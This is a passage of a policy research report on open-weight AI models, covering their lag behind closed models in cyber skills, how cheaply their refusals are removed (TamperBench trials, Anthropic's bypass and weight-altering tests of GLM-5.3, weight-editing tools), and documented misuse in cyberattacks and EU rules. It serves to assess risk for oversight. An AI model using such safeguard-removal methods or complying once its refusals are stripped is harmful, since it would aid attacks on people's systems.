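A small actor who wants a more capable model can also wait and download the next one. The appeal of waiting depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI estimated this gap shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. AISI's researchers tested open and closed models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. They then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance and compared their release dates.

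AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI used a different set of tests and came to a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

| Tester and type of task | Open-weight model | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
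| AISI, short security tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity overall | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

A third group, Lyptus Research, put open-weight models' lag in offensive cybersecurity at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. It found that this time had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models were about one doubling behind.

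AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. GLM-5.3 has since nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, by Anthropic's count. Z.AI published its weights in late August, after a delay of about two weeks and less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

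The lag was longer for attacks with many stages. Irregular compared GLM-5.3's results with a progression it first saw in GPT-5.2, a closed model from about eight months earlier, in December 2025. AISI also estimated a longer lag for networks (almost seven months) than for short tasks (four or five months). Long attacks depend more on planning and persistence, where open-weight models seem to be further behind.

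Suppose a group with $100,000 downloaded GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and wanted to make it better at building exploits. By the earlier estimate, the whole budget would cover just over two weeks of training all the model's weights, and the group would still need engineers and suitable training tasks. If the group's results resembled OpenAI's, the gain would be too small to measure reliably.

If the group waited instead, it could download Kimi K3 in late July and GLM-5.3 about a month later. Over those roughly ten weeks, the best ExploitBench score available to it would rise from 24.4% to 54.4%, and it would still have its $100,000. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so the budget would pay for more than 2,000 attempts at that price.

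Paying for longer attempts can also improve results more than training does. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and about 10.5 hours when it had ten million. OpenAI got much less from extra attempts with gpt-oss, so longer attempts probably help only models that can already make steady progress on a long task.

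The comparison favors waiting in cybersecurity, at least while developers keep publishing strong models at this rate. It is much weaker evidence about biology, because AISI tested only cyber skills and cautions against drawing conclusions about others. Someone who trains a model can also choose which skill to improve, instead of depending on what laboratories choose to train and release.

Training its own model therefore makes the most sense for a small actor that wants a narrow skill that laboratories have neglected and a program can check. Frontis-MA1 shows that a small model can do well in a narrow field, though a company and a university built it with help from stronger models. A small specialized model is also cheaper to run than GLM-5.3.

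An actor can also wait for a newer model and then train it. That model would start with the general skills that gpt-oss lacked, so it would fail less often for reasons unrelated to the skill being trained. But Z.AI has already trained GLM-5.3 heavily on security tasks, so the easiest gains may be gone. OpenAI's test doesn't show which effect is larger, because gpt-oss was too weak an agent.

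## Does AI feedback make safeguards cheaper to remove?

The evidence suggests that AI feedback does little to make safeguards cheaper to remove, because removing them takes little human labeling in the first place. A small actor who downloads a strong model also gets the refusals its developer built in, but these can disappear after very little further training, and some removal methods need no training data at all. A judge model would save much more money if removal required thousands of answers graded by people.

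### Building refusals and removing them

Developers needed a great deal of human work to build safeguards. Even for Constitutional AI, in which a model judged the answers, people wrote tens of thousands of provocative requests. One might expect removing safeguards to take effort on the same scale.

But safeguards are harder to add than to remove. A developer has to teach the model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that look much like them, across a huge range of subjects, without making it useless. A question about which household chemicals are poisonous, for example, could come from a worried parent. Someone removing the refusals only has to get the model to answer everything, and most of its post-training has already taught it to answer.

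*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals. One person could write that many without hiring anyone. The cost of the human labels that helped create the safeguards therefore fell on the developer, not on whoever later removed the safeguards.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* is the broadest test of how well a model's refusals survive tampering by someone who has its weights. The University of Waterloo in Canada led it with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Two of the nine imitated ordinary developers who train a model on harmless data and damage its safeguards by accident.

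The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of 21 models and 9 kinds of tampering, for a total of 7,560 trials, and kept the most harmful result for each combination. The study therefore measures what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than what would happen on a first try.

An automatic evaluator scored each answer to a harmful request between 0 and 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Because a vague answer scores lower than a detailed one, an average of 0.8 does not mean the model answered 80% of the requests.

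The researchers also checked that they had not simply broken the models. They gave each one 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and rejected any result in which the score fell by more than a tenth, such as from 45% to below 40.5%.

Each of the 21 models, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, had at least one version that passed this check and scored above 0.74 for harm. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special protection reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

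The models started from different scores, so tampering accounts for only part of some final scores. Mistral's instruction-following model scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 afterward.

When the researchers removed the limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest harm score, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. Most questions on that test have ten options, so 18% is not far above guessing. Such a model no longer refuses, but much of what it produces is probably wrong. The harm score may not reflect these errors because wrong answers can still be convincing.

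The university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the tested models sound more capable than they were. All 21 models in the sample had 8 billion weights or fewer, and none was close to the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Hossain and colleagues also ran shorter trials on two larger models. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller relative under the same kind of tampering. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. Larger size didn't protect the models in these two cases, but GLM-5.3 is about ten times larger still.

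### GLM-5.3's safeguards

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of the study, reports that GLM-5.3 refuses when asked outright to attack a critical system, but that it complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of trials when Anthropic tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each. With only 50 trials, the true rate for the third method could be lower than 100%, but a rate below about 94% would be unlikely to produce a perfect record.

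Only the 100% result came from a copy with altered weights. The other two approaches used the weights as Z.AI published them, so they required no training, examples or labels. An attacker who accepts success in most attempts could skip removing the safeguards.

Two of the three approaches are impossible with Claude because Anthropic keeps the weights and controls what users can send to the model. Claude refused the third. Much of Claude's advantage over open-weight models therefore comes from restricted access, which more refusal training would not give them.

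Z.AI says it used the two-week delay before publishing the weights to finish safety evaluation and hardening, but Anthropic describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that both statements can be true, since whatever Z.AI added in those two weeks turned out to be removable.

### The price of removal

According to Vonk, Anthropic spent about 2,200 chip-hours on its altered copy, at a cost of roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Vonk also reports Anthropic's estimate that a team with experience of such work would need only about 600 chip-hours, costing $1,200.

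Both figures assume chips at $2 an hour. At the $2.50 to $3 used for earlier estimates, the first attempt would cost $5,500 to $6,600 and the experienced team's $1,500 to $1,800. At any of these prices, the job is slightly too expensive for an individual with $1,000 and trivial for a group with $100,000. Strengthening the same model costs far more. A month of training all of GLM-5.3's weights would cost at least $158,000 in chips alone, and the first attempt's $4,400 is less than 3% of that.

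The figures cover chip time but not salaries, and the difference between $4,400 and $1,200 comes from experience. The alteration did not depend on answers that people had graded or ranked, so AI feedback had no labeling cost to replace.

Most users would not pay even the lower cost of removing safeguards themselves, because other people published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, and anyone with enough hardware could run one.

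### What removal leaves unchanged

Removing refusals makes a model willing to use what it knows, and it adds no knowledge. FAR.AI builds this into its measure of a model's "effective dangerous capabilities":

effective capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests in the same field that it goes along with. The score is the product of the two, so a small model with 40% accuracy and 5% compliance would score 0.02. If tampering raised its compliance to 95%, its score would rise to 0.38, but it could not exceed 0.40 unless accuracy also improved. The same change would raise the score of a larger model with 80% accuracy from 0.04 to 0.76.

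FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs* found that the gap between guarded and unguarded versions of Llama 3 models widened with size, across models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The measure is crude, because a model that knows nothing can still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. But the pattern means the same cheap alteration becomes more dangerous as developers publish stronger models.

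A model can still lack expert skill after its safeguards are removed. Further training made OpenAI's gpt-oss refuse almost no unsafe requests, but it still trailed human experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Removing safeguards also gains little when a model already helps with unsafe requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards, as released, allowed it to help develop exploits.

The loss of quality is harder to judge. *TamperBench* shows that a careful attacker can keep the loss within a tenth on a general test, and Anthropic found no loss on science questions. But results on short questions are a weak guide to performance on long tasks, because small losses compound across steps. If the success rate on each of ten steps fell from 95% to 90%, the share of tasks finished would fall from about 60% to 35%.

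The user also has to supply what the model cannot, which in biology includes materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Software attacks require less from the user. Vonk describes a session in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.AI's prices, that run would have cost $20.40.

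These sessions show how little time an expert now needs. They are weaker evidence about novices, because the security researchers in charge could choose a sensible target and recognize a real result. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the barrier to automated attacks as falling. Anthropic's evidence suggests that it has fallen further since, mainly because the models became more capable.

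### Where AI feedback could still matter

AI feedback might help someone keep an altered model's quality high. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, and *TamperBench* would hardly have been practical without automatic scoring. If each of its 7,560 trials produced 100 answers, grading all 756,000 by hand would cost about $507,000 at $0.67 each, the price of a simple human comparison in 2023. A judge model could grade them for about $2,300, or 0.3 cents each.

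That is a large saving for a research team that wants to compare many models fairly, but it matters much less to someone who wants one usable copy, because they have far fewer answers to check and can read a sample themselves.

AI feedback also has little room to improve the quality of altered models, because existing ways of removing safeguards already preserve most of a model's general ability, at least on short questions. If long tasks suffered more, an actor could in principle restore the lost skill with a self-improvement loop, but that would require the same things as strengthening a model: chips, engineering, and tasks with a reliable check. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Anthropic compared AI feedback with human feedback for this purpose, so the idea that AI feedback yields better altered models is plausible but untested.

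AI agents may lower the cost of removing safeguards more than AI labels do. If experience cuts the chip time for GLM-5.3 from 2,200 hours to 600, an agent with the relevant engineering skill might give a beginner part of that saving. On Anthropic's figures, it could save at most about $3,200. Agents can do routine post-training on small models, but the experiments described so far had them improve skills or repair bad behavior. Success at those tasks is only indirect evidence that they could help remove safeguards.

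Cheap feedback also encourages developers to train models further for ordinary purposes. This can unintentionally weaken refusals, and it could affect more people than deliberate tampering. In *TamperBench*, a Llama model with 8 billion weights had an average harm score of 0.35 after training on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering. The 0.35 probably overstates what a typical developer would see, because the researchers picked the most harmful of 40 settings each time. They also trained on fixed examples rather than in self-improvement loops, so it is unknown whether a loop that rewards only correct code or mathematics weakens refusals as much. A developer who tests only the skill being trained would not notice if it did.

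## What misuse of modified open models has been documented?

Removing safeguards is cheap, and thousands of modified derivatives without them are available to download. Attackers are also using open-weight models to break into computer systems. The public accounts of those attacks do not mention anyone altering the models first, and none describes a small malicious actor running a self-improvement loop. Either may have happened without being reported, because such work would be hard to see from outside.

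The cases can be sorted into four levels by the strength of the evidence of misuse, which is not a measure of how dangerous they are. At the first level, researchers show in a test that a modified model would help someone cause harm. At the second, someone publishes a modified model for others to use. At the third, there is evidence that an attacker used one. At the fourth, investigators trace harm suffered by real victims back to one.

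### Tests by researchers

Most of the evidence so far belongs on the bottom rung. Only OpenAI's test of gpt-oss resembled a full self-improvement loop aimed at harmful skills, and OpenAI is a large laboratory that ran the test on its own training system. *TamperBench* used an automatic evaluator to pick out the most harmful altered models but did not use the scores for training. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 without using any graded answers.

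Landymore's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* describes a test that the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, ran with less specialized equipment. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave them instructions for a chemical attack and wrote a program for stealing credit card details. Removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes. The software edits a model's existing weights without any post-training, so it used no AI feedback.

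These tests show that an altered model will answer, but not whether its answers are right. Anthropic's simulated tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards have a similar limit. Blanco (2026) points out in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that the simulation never ran the model's code. Anthropic therefore measured the model's willingness to help, not whether an attack would have worked.

### Altered models published for others

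Hugging Face is a popular website for sharing AI models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 story from the American broadcaster NPR, counts over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

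Counting by tag is imperfect because it leaves out altered models that have no tag, and because people often repackage one altered model in several formats, which inflates the count. A total of 6,500 would be about 0.2% of the roughly 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in late November.

The most often repeated download figure comes from the developer of one removal tool. He told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which users had downloaded 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. Landymore gives no independent count, and one person may account for many downloads. The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b alone gets 13 million downloads in roughly four months.

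The download figures don't show what people use the models for either. NPR's story mentions people who use altered models to make pornography, but also security researchers, and police who might simulate a terrorist attack. The tool's developer told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

Some publishers are more explicit about what their models are for. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Its content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but the company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it removed that model and left similar ones. The removed model's publisher still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which it claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The makers of a different version said they had tested it by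 having it write working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These are the makers' own advertisements, and they do not show that anyone used the models in an attack.

AI feedback seems to have contributed little to this growth. According to research cited by NPR, models altered by editing their weights directly outnumber those altered in other ways. Better tools are a more likely explanation. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that altering a model once required a senior employee at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He must have meant small models, since a laptop like that could not run GLM-5.3.

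Publishing modified models matters even though a determined criminal could remove the safeguards alone. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals removing safeguards for themselves differs from a website offering the results to everyone. Demand for these models has also attracted criminals who target the people downloading them. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that two models advertised as "uncensored" carried a hidden program for taking control of the user's computer. The models served only as bait, and the attack did not depend on their abilities. Users downloaded the five malicious models 2,428 times in all.

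### Use by attackers

There is much less evidence that attackers have used altered models, and some of it is online claims. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was pointed to a removal tool. Neither case shows that a crime followed or that the model was useful.

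Attackers may not need to alter a model. Axios reported that when GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could prompt it to help them. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, said many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks were not very good. In his view, attackers' skill had "not caught up with the desire" to use AI at scale.

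By the autumn, investigators had firmer evidence that attackers were using open-weight models. In July a developer had published a free program for penetration testing, in which an organization has someone attack its own systems to find weak points. The program is a harness with no model of its own, and it directs whichever model the user connects, from searching for weaknesses to copying data. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an FBI alert of 13 November, dates criminal use of the program to August or earlier. Some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate. Researchers have since found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

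The table shows three campaigns that used this program.

| Target | Reported result | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | theft of personal data on about 67,000 people | criminals seeking money |
| Customers of a cloud backup service | attempted sign-ins to the systems of more than 2,250 customers | a group aligned with the Chinese state |
| More than 200 organizations worldwide | extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries | a group linked to China |

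The evidence for the last row comes from CrowdStrike, a security company, which says the group used a DeepSeek model. Bot Mutiny (November 2026), a website that summarized CrowdStrike's findings, notes that no government or victim had been cited as confirming them. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) says the attackers in the campaigns known at the time used mid-tier, open-weight models and relied on familiar techniques instead of newly discovered flaws.

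The program also works with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the installations that attackers controlled. In its November alert, the FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the work looks like security testing. Attackers have no reason to pay for altering a model that already does the work they want.

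Self-improvement loops may still have helped these attackers indirectly. DeepSeek and Z.AI both describe using AI feedback in post-training. The developers ran and paid for that training, but anyone who uses their models benefits from it.

### Warnings from the authorities

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar account on 24 November, saying it had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed the spread of automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to models that run on a company's own servers, so some of the attacks may not have involved a downloaded model.

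The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools' advantages were speed, persistence, thorough searching and low cost. They left plenty of traces, and ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), about AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of a presidential order. It treats the penetration-testing program as one example of a wider shift toward automated attacks. That week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks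 involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

The FBI's November alert does not mention retrained models, and neither do the technical details of its December warning or Martin's account of what the NCSC said. This is only weak evidence that attackers are not retraining models. The agencies were writing for defenders, who need the same protections whether or not an attacker has changed the weights. The agencies may also have been unable to tell whether a model had been retrained.

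### Harm traced to a model

The South Korean thefts are the clearest case of harm to real victims. According to Vehent, seven financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. CrowdStrike identified the software by recovering configuration files and session histories from the attackers' machines. The evidence links the stolen data to a harness and open-weight models, but not to any change in a model's weights.

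The evidence of misuse is stronger for altered image models. In an earlier case, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face from another site that had banned them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Each was designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, and 404 Media had already shown that people used the first site to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models reported to it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

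This harm depends on modifying the model, because a general image model usually cannot reproduce the face of someone who is not famous. The reporting links the abuse to the site as a whole, not to each of the 5,000 models. Training a model on someone's likeness generally requires pictures of that person rather than graded answers, so this misuse did not depend on human labelers, and AI feedback would not have made it cheaper.

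### Lambert's argument

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assessed GLM-5.3 on 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.AI had published its weights. He thought the model had, by every measure, reached the level of hacking ability that people associated with Claude Mythos Preview. But nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it, and from this he drew the reassuring conclusion that there was little public evidence that anything had changed.

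According to Blanco's summary of the argument, Lambert believes it weakens the case for banning open models. Lambert also suggests that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights, the world would probably have been more or less fine. He thinks incidents would have increased as existing trends sped up, without a sudden jump. He adds that, according to public information, most known AI-assisted attacks used closed models. He concedes that he has much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer will take years to emerge.

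Blanco replies that an attack can happen without anyone tracing it to a particular model. How much the silence means therefore depends on how often investigators succeed. If they trace each serious attack with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that none of n attacks is traced is

P(no attack traced) = (1 − q)^n.

Suppose there have been five serious attacks. If investigators trace half of all such attacks, the chance that all five go untraced is about 3%, so a lack of documented cases would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If they trace only one in twenty, the chance is about 77%, and a lack of documented cases would be very weak evidence. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of attacks with privately run models that investigators trace.

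The number of documented cases may be too low, because a company that runs a closed model can ban and report customers who misuse it, but no company sees what happens on an attacker's own machines. This difference could also explain why the public record contains more attacks with closed models, regardless of which kind attackers use more often. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from the campaign against 200 organizations because the attackers' control server was intermittently exposed to the internet, which a more careful group might have avoided.

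Later events support part of Lambert's argument. The FBI lists GLM among the models that work with the penetration-testing program, but neither the FBI nor the NCSC traces a particular attack to GLM-5.3. The NCSC describes faster and cheaper attacks without new capabilities, which also fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration.

His broader claim that little had changed has held up less well. The South Korean institutions were disclosing their breaches at about the time he wrote, and the FBI issued its first alert five weeks later. Official assessments were also changing. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be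 true because the later attacks exploited familiar weaknesses.

### What would count as evidence

Disputes like this are easier to settle when people make testable predictions in advance. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack.

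The prediction "Attackers will misuse open models" is too vague for events to prove it wrong. A falsifiable prediction is that the attacker in the first major case will have used an open-weight model with altered weights. A closed provider's account records could prove that wrong, as could a file on the attacker's computer that exactly matched the published weights.

Finding altered weights would put a case on the third rung. To put it on the top rung, investigators would also have to show that the alteration mattered, for example by giving the original model the same requests and finding that it refused or failed. Evidence of a self-improvement loop would have to include training records, such as scored attempts and successive versions of the weights. A model's name in a configuration file would not show whether its weights had been altered, because a retrained copy can keep the original's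 name. Accounts of the autumn campaigns mention transcripts, session histories and configuration files, but no altered weights or training records.

The first confirmed case may involve a state rather than a small actor. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, Meta's former technical lead for AI security, discusses how nation states will post-train models such as GLM and Kimi into "billion-dollar cyber weapons". A state would have far more money and staff than a small actor, so its success would be weak evidence that AI feedback had made the same work affordable for a group with $100,000.

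## Do release policies assume that human data is a barrier?

Most release policies do not treat human data as a barrier. Laws in the European Union and the United States set their limits by computing power and sometimes by revenue, while company policies are mostly based on how much danger a model would add. OpenAI discussed data most explicitly when it released gpt-oss, and it assumed that an attacker could get the data. Cheap AI feedback therefore contradicts few of the written rules. It has more bearing on whether developers' tests are realistic, and on rules that treat a small amount of further training as a small change.

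### OpenAI's assumed attacker

In its test of gpt-oss, OpenAI imitated a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time and good software and machines for reinforcement learning. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further post-training. OpenAI also assumed that the attacker "is able to collect in-domain data for harmful capabilities".

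In the same paper's list of limitations, OpenAI writes that collecting data for advanced capabilities "requires careful curation by domain experts". This is the phrase in the paper most likely to suggest a human barrier, but OpenAI was explaining why its own training might have fallen short of the worst case, not describing the attacker. If expert data is hard to collect, an attacker with more of it might do better than OpenAI did, so the scarcity was a reason to doubt the reassuring result.

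OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training the biology version on "in-domain human expert data". The trained model still stayed below the company's "High" risk level. Because OpenAI assumed an attacker with access to human expert data, that conclusion does not depend on labels being expensive.

OpenAI treats its result as an upper limit on what a novice could gain, because a novice would struggle to assemble some of the data. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the AI evaluation group METR, made 22 recommendations about the test, and OpenAI acted on 11. One was to define what people with few resources could do. OpenAI added wording on their computing power, skill and access to data, but postponed estimating their costs. Cheap AI feedback would change those cost estimates much more than it would change the prospects of an attacker with a million dollars.

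### What holds if models write and grade the data

The assumption about money is sound, because even human labels would use only a small part of a seven-figure budget. The budget is also large for this model. Training all 117 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b by the common method takes about 1,870 gigabytes of memory, or at least 24 H100s, which together rent for $60 to $72 an hour. A million dollars would pay for more than a year and a half on those chips, though reinforcement learning would need additional chips to generate the model's attempts.

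The assumption about skill is weaker than it was in 2025, now that AI agents can do routine post-training, at least on small models.

The assumption that human data is a barrier covers several jobs: writing tasks, working out what a correct answer looks like, and grading attempts. In software, models can now do much of this work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.AI needed more training environments than its developers could build, so it had agents build them and, for some tasks, the reward signals too. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's work.

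Z.AI also tested the graders. It built each one without showing it the reference solution, and counted a grader's verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. This test excludes graders that approve or reject everything, but a grader could pass and still accept a plausible repair that is wrong. The test also requires at least one solution already known to be correct.

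OpenAI's biology training already included examples that a model had helped to produce, so the test partly covered this case. The remark about expert curation still applies to biology, because a judge model can't test whether written advice works in the lab, but it now applies much less to software.

Another of OpenAI's assumptions now looks doubtful. The company did not run its worst-case training on AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, partly because it thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the necessary agent skills much. A year later, Z.AI reported in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model scored 39.8% on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7% for GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, so post-training alone had made the model better at post-training other models. This shows that a finished model can have more room for improvement than OpenAI expected, though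 Z.AI is a large developer and GLM is a different model, so the attacker OpenAI had in mind might not have been able to do the same with gpt-oss.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. A person who modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) reserves this for changes that significantly affect the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. As an indication of such a change, it uses computing power:

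computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ if it does not. The law firm Freshfields reads the rule the same way.

The guidelines are not law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

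The Commission expects a modification that crosses the threshold to have used "a significant amount of data", which matters because a provider must publish a summary of its training content and respect copyright. The Commission is concerned with the amount of data and who owns it. A million examples written by a model count towards the threshold the same as a million written by people, and the source of the grades makes no difference.

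The rule assumes that a modest amount of further training changes a model only modestly. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. The criterion would not apply to GLM-5.3, because the rule treats further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much the model improves.

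The counting rules affect self-improvement loops. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The developer need not count the computing used to train a reward model or a teacher model for distillation. For models without systemic risk, only computing that directly updates the weights counts.

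This can leave out much of the work. The Commission approximates training as six operations per weight for each token. Roughly two of those are for running the model forward, so writing a token also takes about two. Suppose a small model writes ten answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best one. For each token in the training data, the loop uses

10 × 2 = 20 operations per weight to write the answers, and 6 to train on the one it keeps.

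The modifier would report six of those 26 operations, less than a quarter of the total.

### What it costs to cross the line

The Commission's formula for estimating computing from hardware is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed actually used. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% use, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴. A PostTrainBench run of ten hours on one chip therefore takes

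1 × 36,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

One third of 10²⁵ operations is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 230,000 times more. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million pays for about 333,000 chip-hours, or 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is about a seventh of that threshold.

The one-third threshold is lower for some models. The gpt-oss model card gives 2.1 million H100-hours for training the larger model, so a third is 700,000 hours. Z.AI has not published a total for GLM-5.3. GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, uses about 40 billion weights per token, and its pre-training began with 27 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that stage comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

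| Model someone modifies | One-third line (operations) | H100 hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk, original computing unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $6.9 million |
| GLM-5, counting only 27 trillion tokens of pre-training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 700,000 | $2.1 million |
| Without systemic risk, original computing unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | $69,000 |

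A small actor with $1 million could not cross any of the first three thresholds, but a company with $100,000 could cross the last by training a small model heavily. The Commission prefers a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model, and it wants to treat developers equally whatever size of model they start from. In practice, people who modify the least capable models are the most likely to become providers.

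GLM-5's estimated training compute is also below 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the level above which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. Later training may have taken GLM-5.3 above that level, and the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities. But the amount of training compute does not by itself determine whether one of the strongest open-weight models for hacking belongs in the EU's highest-risk class.

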